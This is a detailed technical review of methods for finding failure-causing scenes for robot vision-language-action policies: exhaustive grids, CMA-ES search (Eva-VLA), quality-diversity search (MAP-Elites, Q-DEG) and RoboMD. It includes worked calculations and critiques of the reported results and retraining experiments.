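A first pass of five rollouts per cell can miss some of the worst cells. Suppose that seven of the 49 cells have a true failure rate of 60 per cent and the other 42 have a rate of 25 per cent. After five rollouts each, about five of the bad cells and four of the ordinary ones will have failed at least three times. These nine fill nearly all of the ten places in the second round. The other two bad cells usually get no more rollouts, so the error goes uncorrected. The method also uses more than 70 rollouts on each of the ten chosen cells, far more than it needs to tell the bad cells from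 the ordinary ones. With 20 rollouts in every cell, the top seven would on average include about six of the bad ones.

This is an argument against dropping cells after one small batch of rollouts, which smarter adaptive methods don't have to do. *ROBOGATE*, which also has a two-stage search, suggests a variant that repeatedly sends new trials to the regions where the outcome is most uncertain. If a bad cell had few failures in its first five rollouts by chance, its failure rate would still be uncertain, so it could be tested again. A Gaussian process would be a natural model for this because it predicts the failure rate at each position from nearby results, and bad cells tend to have bad neighbours. An and colleagues' search scores each cell separately and doesn't use the clustering they report.

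Random sampling did worse than one would expect. It also gives each cell 20 rollouts on average, and chance variation would leave most cells with between 11 and 29. That makes the estimates a little less reliable, but it hardly seems enough to lower the mean F1 from 0.678 to 0.410. An and colleagues suggest that some cells got too few observations. They report one figure per model and method, without error bars, so it's hard to know how much of the gap would remain if they repeated the searches.

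The size of the grid deserves some suspicion as well. An and colleagues tried grids from four by four to eight by eight on π0.5, always with 20 rollouts per cell:

| Grid | Rollouts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 320 | 0.52 |
| 5 × 5 | 500 | 0.62 |
| 6 × 6 | 720 | 0.69 |
| 7 × 7 | 980 | 0.84 |
| 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 0.58 |

Coarse grids lump good and bad positions together, which explains the first few rows. The sharp drop at the end is harder to explain, because the eight-by-eight grid has smaller cells and just as many rollouts in each. One likely cause is that its cells cut across the squares of the 14-by-14 reference map, while each cell of a seven-by-seven grid covers exactly four squares. If so, the choice of seven partly reflects how An and colleagues divided the reference map, and seven may not be best for a tester with a different table.

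They also chose the grid size using π0.5 and LIBERO, then included π0.5 in the comparison, where it scores highest of the five models. Excluding it leaves the order of the three methods unchanged and the gaps between them roughly the same, with a mean F1 of 0.64 for the even grid, 0.48 for adaptive sampling and 0.37 for random sampling.

### Always returning seven cells

On UniVLA, the search has a recall of 1.00 but a precision of only 0.29. The reference region contains just eight small squares, and the search found all of them. The search always returns seven cells, which cover 28 small squares, so the highest possible precision is 8/28, or 0.29.

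OpenVLA-OFT has the opposite problem. Its reference region works out at 41 squares, so 28 returned squares could cover at most 68 per cent of it, and the search reached 63 per cent. (The adaptive and random scores imply a region of only about 34 squares for the same model. All three methods should have the same answer key, so there may be an error in the figures, or the methods may not have returned equal areas.)

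A tester who doesn't already know the size of the blind spot would do better to return every cell whose ratio passes a threshold. This could return two or three cells for UniVLA, and should usually return none for a policy without blind spots. The log-likelihood ratio would be useful here because it gives a natural way to set the threshold. With 49 cells, a threshold of about 5 would produce a false alarm only a few times in a hundred on a table where the distractor is equally likely to cause failure in every cell.

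### Retraining on the bad positions

After the search, An and colleagues collected new demonstrations with the distractor in the regions they had found, and fine-tuned each policy on them. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Then they repeated the exhaustive evaluation. Overall failure rates fell by between 40 and 85 per cent. The smallest improvement was UniVLA's on LIBERO, from 15 to 9 per cent, and the largest was π0's. Three of the models changed as follows:

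| Model | LIBERO, before | LIBERO, after | VLA-Arena, before | VLA-Arena, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 27% | 4% | 49% | 16% |
| π0.5 | 31% | 16% | 36% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 33% | 11% | 58% | 26% |

The differences between good and bad regions shrank too. The LLR fell by more than 92 per cent in every case, and clustering fell in all but one. The exception was π0.5 on VLA-Arena, where there was little clustering to begin with and Moran's I rose from 0.21 to 0.24.

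These large gains can't all have come from the blind spots. For π0 on LIBERO, the reference region covers 12 per cent of the table, so failures there can account for at most 12 of the 27 percentage points. Retraining removed 23 points, so at least 11 must have come from positions outside the region, even though An and colleagues had aimed the new demonstrations at the blind spots.

This is good for the policy, but it leaves doubt about whether the search made the difference. Perhaps the policies had rarely seen an extra object during training, and demonstrations with a distractor in any position would have helped nearly as much. Retraining a second copy on the same number of demonstrations with the distractor placed at random would test this, much as Ren and Majumdar compared generated object shapes with random ones. An and colleagues compare their retrained π0.5 with versions fine-tuned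 on the ordinary data of three benchmarks, which doesn't separate the effect of choosing the positions from the effect of having more data with distractors.

An and colleagues also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining on π0.5. Its failure rate on LIBERO fell from 31 per cent to 16 after the first round and 8 after the second, then rose to 10 after the third. They recommend stopping after one round because the later gains are smaller and less steady. The second round's gain was smaller in percentage points, but it halved the remaining failures, and someone who needs a reliable robot may think that worth another 980 rollouts and a new batch of demonstrations.

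The third round seems to have made the policy somewhat worse. If each evaluation took around 9,800 rollouts, a rise from 8 to 10 per cent is too large to be sampling error, though it might not appear in a training run with a different random seed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar result on physical robots, where the policy did worse in some conditions after training on extra demonstrations. A tester therefore has to rerun the whole map after retraining, since checking only the repaired regions would miss new failures elsewhere.

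The benefits only partly carried over to other benchmarks. On VLA-Arena, the π0.5 policy fine-tuned for LIBERO succeeded in 4 per cent of rollouts before the extra training and 14 per cent after. On VLABench, it never succeeded before or after the training, but a score that gives partial credit for following the instruction rose from 0.28 to 0.32.

Adding a second distractor and a rotation for each would increase the same kind of grid from 980 rollouts to more than two million. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* suggests that the advantage of choosing tests actively rather than randomly may become clearer as the number of factors grows. The Gaussian process that *ROBOGATE* proposes for choosing tests actively itself needs approximations at about eight dimensions or more.

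## Evolutionary search for the most damaging scene

Each extra number makes a seven-step grid seven times as large, so testing every cell soon becomes unaffordable:

| Numbers that vary | Cells | Rollouts at 20 per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 980 |
| 3 | 343 | 6,860 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 48,020 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 2,352,980 |

An evolution strategy avoids most of this work. It tries a few scenes, keeps the ones where the policy does worst, and generates new scenes near them. This finds one region where the policy does badly, but doesn't produce a complete map. Liu and colleagues' Eva-VLA uses a popular method of this kind, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES).

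### One iteration of CMA-ES

CMA-ES draws its candidates from a normal distribution. With two coordinates, the draws form a cloud of points, dense in the middle and thin at the edges. Three quantities describe the cloud: its centre m, its overall spread σ, and a covariance matrix C that sets its shape and tilt. Each new candidate is

x = m + σ · N(0, C)

where N(0, C) is a random draw with mean zero and covariance C. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, presents the method as a way to minimise a cost. To look for failures instead, a tester ranks the candidates with the highest failure rate first.

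In an invented example, the search moves a picture around a table. It starts from the centre, m = (0, 0), with σ = 10 cm and a round cloud. It draws six positions and runs the policy ten times with the picture in each:

| Position (cm) | Failures in 10 rollouts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 8) | 8 | 1/2 |
| (9, 6) | 6 | 1/3 |
| (6, 12) | 5 | 1/6 |
| (−4, 10) | 2 | none |
| (3, −14) | 1 | none |
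| (−8, −5) | 1 | none |

The weights follow a simple scheme that Hansen suggests, which keeps about half the candidates and gives more weight to those with a higher rank. The new centre is the weighted average of the three positions kept:

- x: 12/2 + 9/3 + 6/6 = 10
- y: 8/2 + 6/3 + 12/6 = 8

The cloud therefore moves to (10, 8). To reshape it, the algorithm takes the steps that led from the old centre to the three positions and divides them by σ, which gives (1.2, 0.8), (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.2). It then blends the old covariance matrix with the weighted spread of these steps y_i:

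new C = (1 − c) · C + c · Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ

Here w_i are the weights and c is a learning rate. With c = 0.5,

- variance in x: 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1.05 ≈ 1.03
- variance in y: 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.68 = 0.84
- covariance of x and y: 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.78 = 0.39

The round cloud of candidates has become an ellipse. If σ stays at 10 cm, the cloud's standard deviation is about 11.5 cm in the direction the centre just moved and 7.3 cm perpendicular to it. The next six candidates will mostly lie further along the direction that has worked so far.

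The algorithm measures the steps from the old centre, which helps keep its cloud from shrinking too soon. The three positions are close together, so their spread around the new centre is only about 2 cm along each axis. An algorithm that used this spread would shrink its cloud to almost nothing after one iteration, perhaps well short of the worst position. Hansen warns that methods that measure from the new centre are prone to converge too early, especially when they keep only a few candidates.

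The spread σ has its own update rule, which *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) explains is based on an "evolution path", a running sum of the recent moves of the centre. If the moves keep pointing the same way, the path grows long and σ increases. If they cancel out, σ shrinks. The full algorithm also uses such a path to stretch C, because the products y_i y_iᵀ lose the sign of a step, so (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.2, −0.8) contribute the same. Without the path, steady progress in one direction would have the same effect on C as going back and forth.

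Hansen gives a rough time scale of n²/μ_eff iterations for learning the shape of the cloud with n coordinates, where μ_eff is the effective number of candidates that count towards the update, typically about a quarter of those tried. With ten candidates per iteration, this comes to about two iterations for two coordinates and six for four. For the 25 numbers that Zhao and colleagues vary, it comes to 250 iterations, or 2,500 scenes, still far fewer than a grid would need.

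### Flat scores, noise and separate bad regions

CMA-ES uses only the order of the candidates, so equal scores give it no information. Suppose a policy fails 5 per cent of the time outside its bad region, and ten candidates from outside that region get one rollout each. All ten succeed in about 60 per cent of iterations (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). Their order is then arbitrary, so the centre of the search moves at random and the covariance matrix C doesn't change on average. The same happens in a region where the policy always fails.

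Noise can rank the candidates in the wrong order. Suppose two positions have true failure rates of 50 and 30 per cent. With one rollout each, and ties broken at random, the more damaging position ranks first only 60 per cent of the time. Raising this to 82 per cent takes ten rollouts each. Hansen reports that his recommended learning rate for C worked on every noise-free function he had tried, but this is little evidence that it will work for robot rollouts, which are noisy. For noisy problems, he suggests spreading the candidates more widely and moving the centre only part of the way towards the selected ones. The wider spread makes the true differences between candidates larger relative to the noise, and the smaller move reduces the influence of a single lucky draw.

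A normal distribution also has only one peak. Suppose the picture causes failures 20 cm to the left and 20 cm to the right of the starting point, but is harmless in between. If the search selects positions from both sides, the new centre may well fall in the harmless middle. The distribution widens sideways, and after a few more iterations it will probably settle on one side. The tester then finds only one bad region and has no indication that there was another.

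Liu and colleagues argue that searching for a distribution, instead of a single worst scene, helps the search explore and makes it less likely to get stuck in a local optimum. This may help early on, while the distribution is wide, but the final distribution still has one centre. They could run the search several times from different starting points to see whether it ends in the same place. Hansen doesn't aim for the global optimum, because he thinks it is often neither feasible nor relevant in practice.

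### What Eva-VLA changes

Liu and colleagues run a separate search for each of three families of change. One rotates important objects in the scene about all three axes. Another adds a pool of light with a given centre, radius r and intensity I, whose brightness at distance d from the centre is

L = I · exp( −d² / 2r² )

so it falls to 61 per cent of its peak at one radius and 14 per cent at two.

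The third family is the closest to distractor placement. It moves an unaltered barcode, QR code or everyday picture around the tabletop, and a margin of a third keeps the image away from the edges of the table's texture. The margin keeps the image whole and limits the search to the part of the table where the robot works and a picture is likely to matter.

To score each candidate, Liu and colleagues combine deviation from the normal actions with the bonus for failure:

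score = −Σ cos( normal action, new action ) + λ · (1 if the task fails, otherwise 0)

The sum runs over the N time steps of the rollout. (This λ is a constant and has nothing to do with the number of candidates, for which the CMA-ES literature uses the same letter.) The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so the sum lies between −N and N. With any λ above 2N, every failure therefore scores higher than every success. With 200 steps and λ = 1,000, for example:

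- success, with actions identical to normal: −200
- success by another route, with an average cosine of 0.4: −80
- failure, with an average cosine of 0.9: −180 + 1,000 = 820

Ranking tied candidates by how far the policy's actions deviate largely solves the problem of flat scores. When the policy succeeds in all ten candidate scenes, the search can still move towards the ones that disturb it most. The drawback is that when the policy fails in all ten, the ranking depends only on deviation, so the search moves towards the strangest behaviour, which isn't necessarily where the policy fails most reliably.

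Each search runs for 50 iterations of ten candidates, 500 in all, unless the score levels off earlier. Liu and colleagues also adjust the step size during the search to speed up convergence. In their plots for the four LIBERO task suites, failure rates climb steeply over the first 20 iterations and flatten between iterations 40 and 50. The plateau shows that the candidates have converged, but there may be a worse scene elsewhere.

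### Random and optimised positions

These are the average failure rates over the four suites for the family that moves a picture:

| Model | No picture | Random position | Optimised position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 33% | 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 21% | 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 14.3% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 12% | 46% |

A picture in a random position adds between 7 and 16 percentage points to the failure rate. Moving it to the position that the search found adds another 34 to 50. UniVLA does better than OpenVLA-OFT when the position is random but worse when it is optimised, so someone choosing between them from a random test alone would pick the model that is more vulnerable to the worst placements.

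Failure rates are higher on longer tasks. With the picture in its optimised position, OpenVLA-OFT fails about 50 per cent of the time on average across the three suites of shorter tasks, and 76 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Long. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors compound over long sequences. But a robot that has to do two things in a row, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of failure, would fail 75 per cent of the time anyway. With random positions, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 28 per cent, while the measured rate is 39 per cent, so errors may compound somewhat in that case.

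Liu and colleagues take the gap between random and optimised positions as evidence that their optimiser is needed. I think the gap shows that position matters a great deal, but not that CMA-ES is a good way to find the bad positions, because the random column is an average over all the positions drawn. The fair comparison is with the worst of 500 random positions, which would be hard to beat when there are only two coordinates to search. If the bad region covered 1 per cent of the permitted area, 500 random draws would hit it about five times on average and would miss it altogether less than one time in a hundred.

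Recognising those five hits is harder, because a single failed rollout is weak evidence. At π0.5's random failure rate of 12 per cent, about 60 of the 500 positions would fail. Running each of those ten more times would take 600 rollouts, for a total of 1,100. An and colleagues' grid takes 980 and returns a map of the whole table. CMA-ES, at one rollout per candidate, needs 500. For this family, it saves about half the rollouts at best, and a tester may prefer to run the full grid and get the map. The case for CMA-ES is much stronger for the light, which is described by four numbers, so the same kind of grid would take 48,020 rollouts.

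Selection noise would inflate the rates in the optimised column unless they come from fresh rollouts. Liu and colleagues report 50 trials on each of the ten tasks in a suite. They presumably ran these after the search had finished, though they don't state this in their description of the protocol. If so, the trials are a proper retest, with a standard error of about two percentage points per suite.

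### How narrow the bad region is

Liu and colleagues also took the distribution that a search had found, made it ten times as wide and drew new scenes from it. On one suite, this lowered π0.5's failure rate from 75 per cent to 17 per cent, the same rate as for random draws.

This is good evidence that the search found specific changes that break π0.5. If any change of that kind were enough, sampling from a wider cloud would have done nearly as much damage. A cloud ten times as wide covers 100 times the area with two coordinates and 1,000 times the volume with three, so few of the new draws land where the old ones did.

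The size of the bad region is less clear. At most 23 per cent of draws from the wide distribution can have a failure rate of 75 per cent or more, because that share would already account for the whole 17 per cent overall failure rate (0.17/0.75 ≈ 0.23). If π0.5 fails 4 per cent of the time everywhere else, as it does on average in unchanged scenes, the limit is about 18 per cent. The results would also fit a region covering a tenth of the range, or a tiny fraction of it. An and colleagues' map for π0.5, made with a solid distractor, had a bad region covering 11 per cent of the table.

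### Rotated objects and impossible tasks

Rotation gave the highest failure rates of the three families for both OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. These are the averages over the four suites:

| Family | OpenVLA, random | OpenVLA, optimised | OpenVLA-OFT, random | OpenVLA-OFT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | 56% | 83% | 42% | 68% |
| Light | 38% | 63% | 26% | 48% |
| Position of a picture | 33% | 71% | 21% | 56% |

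The failure rates under rotation are harder to interpret than those for pictures, because some orientations may make the task impossible. A search for failures will favour impossible scenes because they always fail, though Liu and colleagues argue that narrower limits on rotation would bias the test. If 39 per cent of orientations made the task impossible and the rest had no effect, random rotation would raise OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate from 4.7 to 42 per cent, the rate they measured.

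OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate of 68 per cent is some evidence against this extreme explanation. If impossible orientations were that common in every task, a competent search should find them and push the failure rate close to 100 per cent. But 68 per cent is an average, so some tasks could still have been made impossible while others were barely affected.

Failure rates for individual tasks would show whether some tasks fail much more often than others. The first version of the paper gives a standard deviation across tasks, but the values for OpenVLA-OFT under optimised rotation are too small to be right. They are between 2 and 4 percentage points, depending on the suite, which would mean that every task fails about equally often. With 50 trials per task, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points even if all the tasks had the same true failure rate. The figures may be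 mislabelled standard errors, in which case they don't rule out a mixture of tasks that fail often and tasks that rarely fail.

A simple remedy would be to let objects turn only about the vertical axis. A mug with its handle on the far side is common, and a robot can usually still pick it up. Toppled objects could stay in the test if a motion planner found a workable grasp for them.

### Retraining and trials on a real arm

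Liu and colleagues also retrained π0.5 using the scenes they had found. With the picture in its optimised position, the failure rate fell from 45.5 to 24.3 per cent. The retrained policy still fails twice as often as the original policy did with the picture in a random position.

The significance of the improvement depends on where the picture was placed in the second test. If it was in the old positions, the result shows that π0.5 learned to handle those, but a new search might find others that are just as bad. Only a new search against the retrained policy can show that the worst case has improved.

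For the physical trials, Liu and colleagues used an AgileX Piper arm with a simple gripper and one fixed external camera. OpenVLA, trained on real-robot data from BridgeData V2, had to grasp, position and place objects. Each of the three families had 50 trials, and the attacks succeeded in 44.6 per cent of them on average, or about 67 out of 150.

This shows that such changes can coincide with frequent failures on a real robot. Working out how many of the failures they caused requires the same arm's failure rate in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA fails 23.5 per cent of the time in unchanged LIBERO scenes, and a real arm may well fail more often. If the arm failed 25 per cent of the time in an unchanged scene, the changes would account for about 20 percentage points of the failure rate. If it failed 40 per cent of the time, they would account for fewer than five.

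Fifty trials is also a tenth of the number one search takes in simulation, so the trials presumably tested changes chosen in advance rather than running a full search on the arm. A direct test of the search would place the same picture on a real table, both in the position found in simulation and in several random positions, and compare the failure rates.

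## Searches that collect many different failures

A search with CMA-ES usually ends in one region of failures, and a tester may not learn much from the worst scene there. If the robot always fails in a scene with a mug next to the bowl, a dim light and a tilted camera, the cause could be any one of these or some combination. Retraining the policy on that scene may also leave its other weaknesses unfixed.

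Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, raise another objection, that the worst case tends to be easy to find and unlikely to happen. Their example is a person steering a robot arm who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way. They would rather know how badly a person can steer before the robot fails, or how close two objects can be before the robot confuses them. Finding these limits requires collecting failures from a range of conditions.

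### One best candidate per cell

A quality-diversity search sorts scenes into kinds and keeps the best candidate of each kind, where "best" means the scene in which the robot does worst. The tester picks a few measures, such as the distance between two objects, and divides their range into cells. The collection of cells is called the archive. The search tries to make this total as large as possible:

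total = Σ (score of the worst scene found in cell i)

An empty cell counts as zero. The total rises when the search fills an empty cell or finds a worse scene for a filled one. A second, equally bad scene in the same cell adds nothing.

The simplest algorithm of this kind is MAP-Elites:

1. Run some random scenes and put each in its cell.
2. Pick a stored scene at random and change its numbers slightly.
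3. Run the new scene and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or holds a scene with a lower score, then return to step 2.

Suppose the measure is the distance from a mug to the bowl, divided into 5 cm cells. The archive holds a scene with the mug 7 cm away, where the policy fails 60 per cent of the time. The search then moves the mug to 11 cm, where the policy fails 30 per cent of the time. CMA-ES would rank the new scene below the old one and probably drop it. MAP-Elites stores it as the first scene in the 10–15 cm cell, and may later use it to reach a scene at 16 cm where the policy fails much more often. Nikolaidis (2024) calls such intermediate scenes "stepping stones" in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*.

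### Earlier searches over object arrangements

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested shared autonomy, in which a person steers the arm with a joystick while the robot predicts which object the person wants and helps reach it. Their search placed two bottles in a 25 by 20 cm area and shifted five points on the simulated person's path by up to 5 cm each. It scored each scene by the time the arm took to reach the intended bottle, up to a limit of ten seconds. The archive sorted scenes by the distance between the bottles and by how far the simulated person strayed from a straight path.

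After 10,000 scenes, MAP-Elites had filled 63 per cent of the cells, compared with 48 per cent for random sampling and 39 per cent for CMA-ES. Random sampling covers less than one might expect because uniformly random positions don't produce uniformly random distances. Most pairs of bottles end up a middling distance apart, and very few end up close together or at opposite corners. (These percentages measure breadth only, since a cell counts as filled even if the robot does well in it.)

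The archive also included unexpected failures in which the person steered almost perfectly. In one such scene that Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed, one bottle stood close behind the other. The arm reached the nearer bottle on its way to the further one and stayed there. They traced this to the robot's cost function, which dropped near each bottle and made the robot too confident that the nearest one was the goal. When they removed that part of the cost, the arm reached the right bottle. Finding a cause that an engineer can fix is much more useful than finding a single worst scene. The researchers also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a real joystick.

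Running ten thousand simulations takes a long time when each task lasts several minutes. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, therefore trained a neural network to predict how a scene would turn out. Their search uses the network's predictions to find the most promising scenes, runs those in the simulator, and retrains the network on the results. With the same number of simulations, this method clearly beat MAP-Elites in two of three test settings and did not differ significantly from it in the third. The team also recreated four of the scenes with a Kinova arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. This showed that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but it did not measure how often they would.

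Bhatt and colleagues also found a problem with repairing invalid layouts. If the search places an object outside the workspace, the repair moves it to the nearest edge. The search can then neglect the interior and keep proposing positions further outside, which all end up at the edge. They prevent this by lowering a scene's score according to how much repair it needed.

### How Q-DEG chooses its scenes

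The robots in those studies inferred a person's goal from the person's movements, so the look of the scene hardly mattered. Zhao and colleagues bring quality-diversity search to VLA models, with a method they call Q-DEG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation). It keeps the instruction fixed and varies the scene, whereas Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, search over the wording of the instruction. One iteration of Q-DEG goes as follows:

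1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes, each described by 25 numbers, and the repair program corrects layouts that contradict the instruction.
2. The policy attempts the task four times in each scene. The score is the share of failures, or zero if all four attempts fail.
3. The policy's internal activations at the start of the rollouts determine which cell the scene belongs to.
4. CMA-ES ranks the scenes by their score, minus a threshold for the cell and minus the cost of any repair, and moves its distribution towards the best ones.
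5. The thresholds of the cells that received scenes go up, unless the scores were too low to raise them.

The activations come from the last layer before the policy produces its actions, and there are between 1,024 and 4,096 of them, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues compress them to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. These numbers capture about half the variation, and a grid of 100 by 100 cells covers their range.

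Using activations means the tester doesn't need to guess in advance which features of a scene matter, but the resulting cells have no plain meaning. Fontaine and Nikolaidis could see from their archive that failures occurred when the bottles were close together, but a position on Q-DEG's grid doesn't correspond to a similar description of the scene. The activations also come from the start of the rollout, before the arm has moved. Two scenes may give similar activations and fail for different reasons, and a new table colour could put a scene in a different cell without producing a new kind of failure.

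The thresholds deal with a problem of coarse scores. With four rollouts, and zero for a total failure, a scene can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If CMA-ES earned credit only for beating the best scene in a cell, a second scene with a score of 0.75 would earn nothing, and many candidates would tie. Q-DEG instead gives each cell a threshold t, which starts at zero and rises slowly:

new t = 0.9 · t + 0.1 · max(score, t)

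If five scenes in a row land in the same cell and each scores 0.75, they count for 0.75, 0.675, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.49. The fifth counts for slightly less than a scene that scores 0.5 in a new cell. The search can therefore stay in a high-scoring region for some time before it becomes worthwhile to move elsewhere.

This doesn't help where the policy always fails or never fails, because every scene then scores zero, the thresholds stay at zero, and the candidates remain tied. When no scene in a batch beats its threshold, Q-DEG picks an occupied cell and restarts CMA-ES from the worst scene in it.

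It isn't clear how much the thresholds add to the variety of failures found. The grid has 10,000 cells and a search with 3,200 rollouts tries only 800 scenes, so at least 92 per cent of the cells stay empty. If every scene landed in a new cell, all the thresholds would be zero and Q-DEG would rank scenes just as plain CMA-ES does, apart from the repair cost. CMA-ES starts with a narrow distribution, so scenes probably land in the same cells fairly often. But Zhao and colleagues don't test the thresholds and the restarts separately, and the restarts alone might account for much of the variety.

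### Q-DEG against randomisation and CMA-ES

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler methods on π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, using the ten tasks of LIBERO-Spatial. The first, randomisation, draws scenes from a fixed, narrow normal distribution around the default scene. The second, plain CMA-ES, searches for scenes with high failure rates and ignores variety. Each method had 3,200 rollouts, and they counted the scenes that produced at least one success and one failure in four attempts.

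All three methods found hundreds of these scenes. Q-DEG and CMA-ES found similar numbers for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but Q-DEG found more for π0.5, the most robust of the three models. Zhao and colleagues think stepping stones explain this lead.

Q-DEG's scenes were also more varied for every model, as measured by the average distance between pairs of scenes according to DINOv2, a network that summarises images. This is a reasonable measure of how different the scenes look, but it is less informative about how many different weaknesses the search found, because moving the camera or recolouring the table changes an image a great deal.

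Uniform sampling over the full ranges also produced varied scenes, but most were too hard for the policies to solve. OpenVLA-OFT sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed in only about 29 of the 800 scenes.

Each method then set aside a fifth of its mixed-outcome scenes as a test set. These are the success rates of the original models:

| Model | Default tasks | Randomisation's scenes | CMA-ES's scenes | Q-DEG's scenes |
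|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

Q-DEG appears to be the best way to find difficult scenes only in the π0.5 row. π0-FAST succeeds nearly twice as often on Q-DEG's scenes as on those from randomisation, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeds about as often on CMA-ES's scenes as on Q-DEG's. These weaker results aren't necessarily a flaw in Q-DEG, because it gives credit for reaching a new cell even when the failure rate there is modest.

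None of these figures, including those for randomisation, estimates an average-case failure rate, because the test sets leave out every scene with four successes or four failures. Leaving those scenes out can change the failure rate a lot. Suppose a policy fails 2 per cent of the time in 900 scenes and 50 per cent of the time in another 100, for an average of 6.8 per cent. About 70 of the easy scenes and 88 of the hard ones would have mixed outcomes in four attempts, and the failure rate over those 158 scenes is about 29 per cent.

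Some of the test sets are also small. π0.5's success rates on the scenes from randomisation are consistent with whole numbers of successes out of 168 rollouts, or 42 scenes with four attempts each. OpenVLA-OFT's rates are consistent with 96 rollouts, or 24 scenes.

The failures also can't be attributed to distractor placement, because the searches change much else at the same time, including the positions of the target bowl and the plate. A follow-up test could reset everything except the distractors in each bad scene to its default and run the policy again. Any scene that still had a high failure rate would be a case of bad distractor placement.

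### Training the policy on its own successes

Q-DEG is mainly meant to improve the policy. From each scene with mixed outcomes, it keeps the shortest successful rollout and trains the policy to imitate that rollout. The only human demonstrations it needs are a tenth of the original training data, which Zhao and colleagues mixed in so that the policy wouldn't forget its usual tasks. They used the same training method on the successes that randomisation and CMA-ES had collected.

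The biggest improvement was π0.5's on Q-DEG's own held-out scenes, where the success rate rose from 38.0 to 81.8 per cent. The next table averages the three difficult test sets for each model and gives the default tasks separately:

| Retrained on scenes from | π0-FAST, difficult | π0-FAST, default | OpenVLA-OFT, difficult | OpenVLA-OFT, default | π0.5, difficult | π0.5, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
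| No retraining | 37.3% | 96.8% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 56.8% | 98.4% |
| Randomisation | 43.0% | 68.6% | 61.9% | 94.8% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| CMA-ES | 33.2% | 82.6% | 57.5% | 86.7% | 74.3% | 93.6% |
| Q-DEG | 44.9% | 89.6% | 74.4% | 93.8% | 76.0% | 95.6% |

Q-DEG performs best on the difficult scenes for all three models, but its lead is large only for OpenVLA-OFT. For the other two, it leads the next best method by less than two percentage points. Its advantage is clearer on the default tasks, where it harms performance less than CMA-ES does for all three models and less than randomisation does for two.

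This experiment includes a policy retrained on random scenes, a control that An and colleagues' retraining lacked. It still doesn't isolate the benefit of variety, because a method that finds more scenes with mixed outcomes also has more successes to train on. On both CMA-ES's and Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5 did best after training with the method that found them, by about 11 percentage points over training with the other method. Neither collection of scenes seems to cover the weaknesses that the other exposes.

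Uniform sampling also did better than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They call its π0.5 results comparable to randomisation's, but the policy retrained on uniform samples succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time on the difficult scenes and 94.0 per cent on the default tasks, against 63.1 and 85.6 per cent for randomisation. For a robust policy, sampling widely and discarding the hopeless scenes may be a decent alternative to a search, and it takes less computation. It is useless for a policy like π0-FAST, because the sampling produced nothing to imitate.

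Q-DEG's retraining raised the failure rate on default tasks from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent for π0.5 and from 3.2 to 10.4 per cent for π0-FAST, a loss that Zhao and colleagues describe as minor. If a robot meets a mixture of the default scenes and the difficult ones in these test sets, retraining reduces π0.5's overall failures only when more than about one scene in eight is difficult. For π0-FAST, nearly half the scenes would have to be difficult.

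### Trials on a Kinova arm

Zhao and colleagues also retrained π0.5 for two tasks on a real Kinova JACO arm, grabbing a bowl from the centre of the table and grabbing the bowl next to a plate. They built simulated copies of both tasks and trained the policy on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. They then gave each search 832 simulated rollouts and retrained the policy on the successful ones. The original policy received the same amount of extra training on its old demonstrations, so its worse results weren't due to less training.

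Each version had 20 trials per task on the real arm. A trial succeeded if the gripper closed in around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, so the robot didn't have to lift or place the bowl. Zhao and colleagues report that the Q-DEG version did better than the other three, which often left the gripper in the wrong place.

Twenty trials per version can reveal only large differences. If two versions each succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The trials test whether training in simulation helps on a real table, but not whether the scenes found in simulation cause failures there. To test that, the experimenters would have to rebuild some of those scenes around the real arm.

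### RoboMD and changes it hasn't tried

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a reinforcement learning agent to find the failures of a robot's manipulation policy. In the simpler version, people write a list of possible changes to the scene, and the agent applies changes from it one after another until the robot fails. It might turn the table black, then halve the light, then resize the table. The agent receives a reward when the robot fails and a penalty when the robot succeeds. After training, the probability the agent gives each change estimates how likely that change is to cause a failure.

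A list can't include everything, so the fuller version replaces it with a continuous space in which every scene is a point described by 512 numbers. A network computes the point from an image and a short description of the change, and learns from rollouts with known outcomes. For two rollouts whose points are a distance d apart, the training loss is

- d, if both succeeded or both failed
- max(0, m − d), if one succeeded and the other failed

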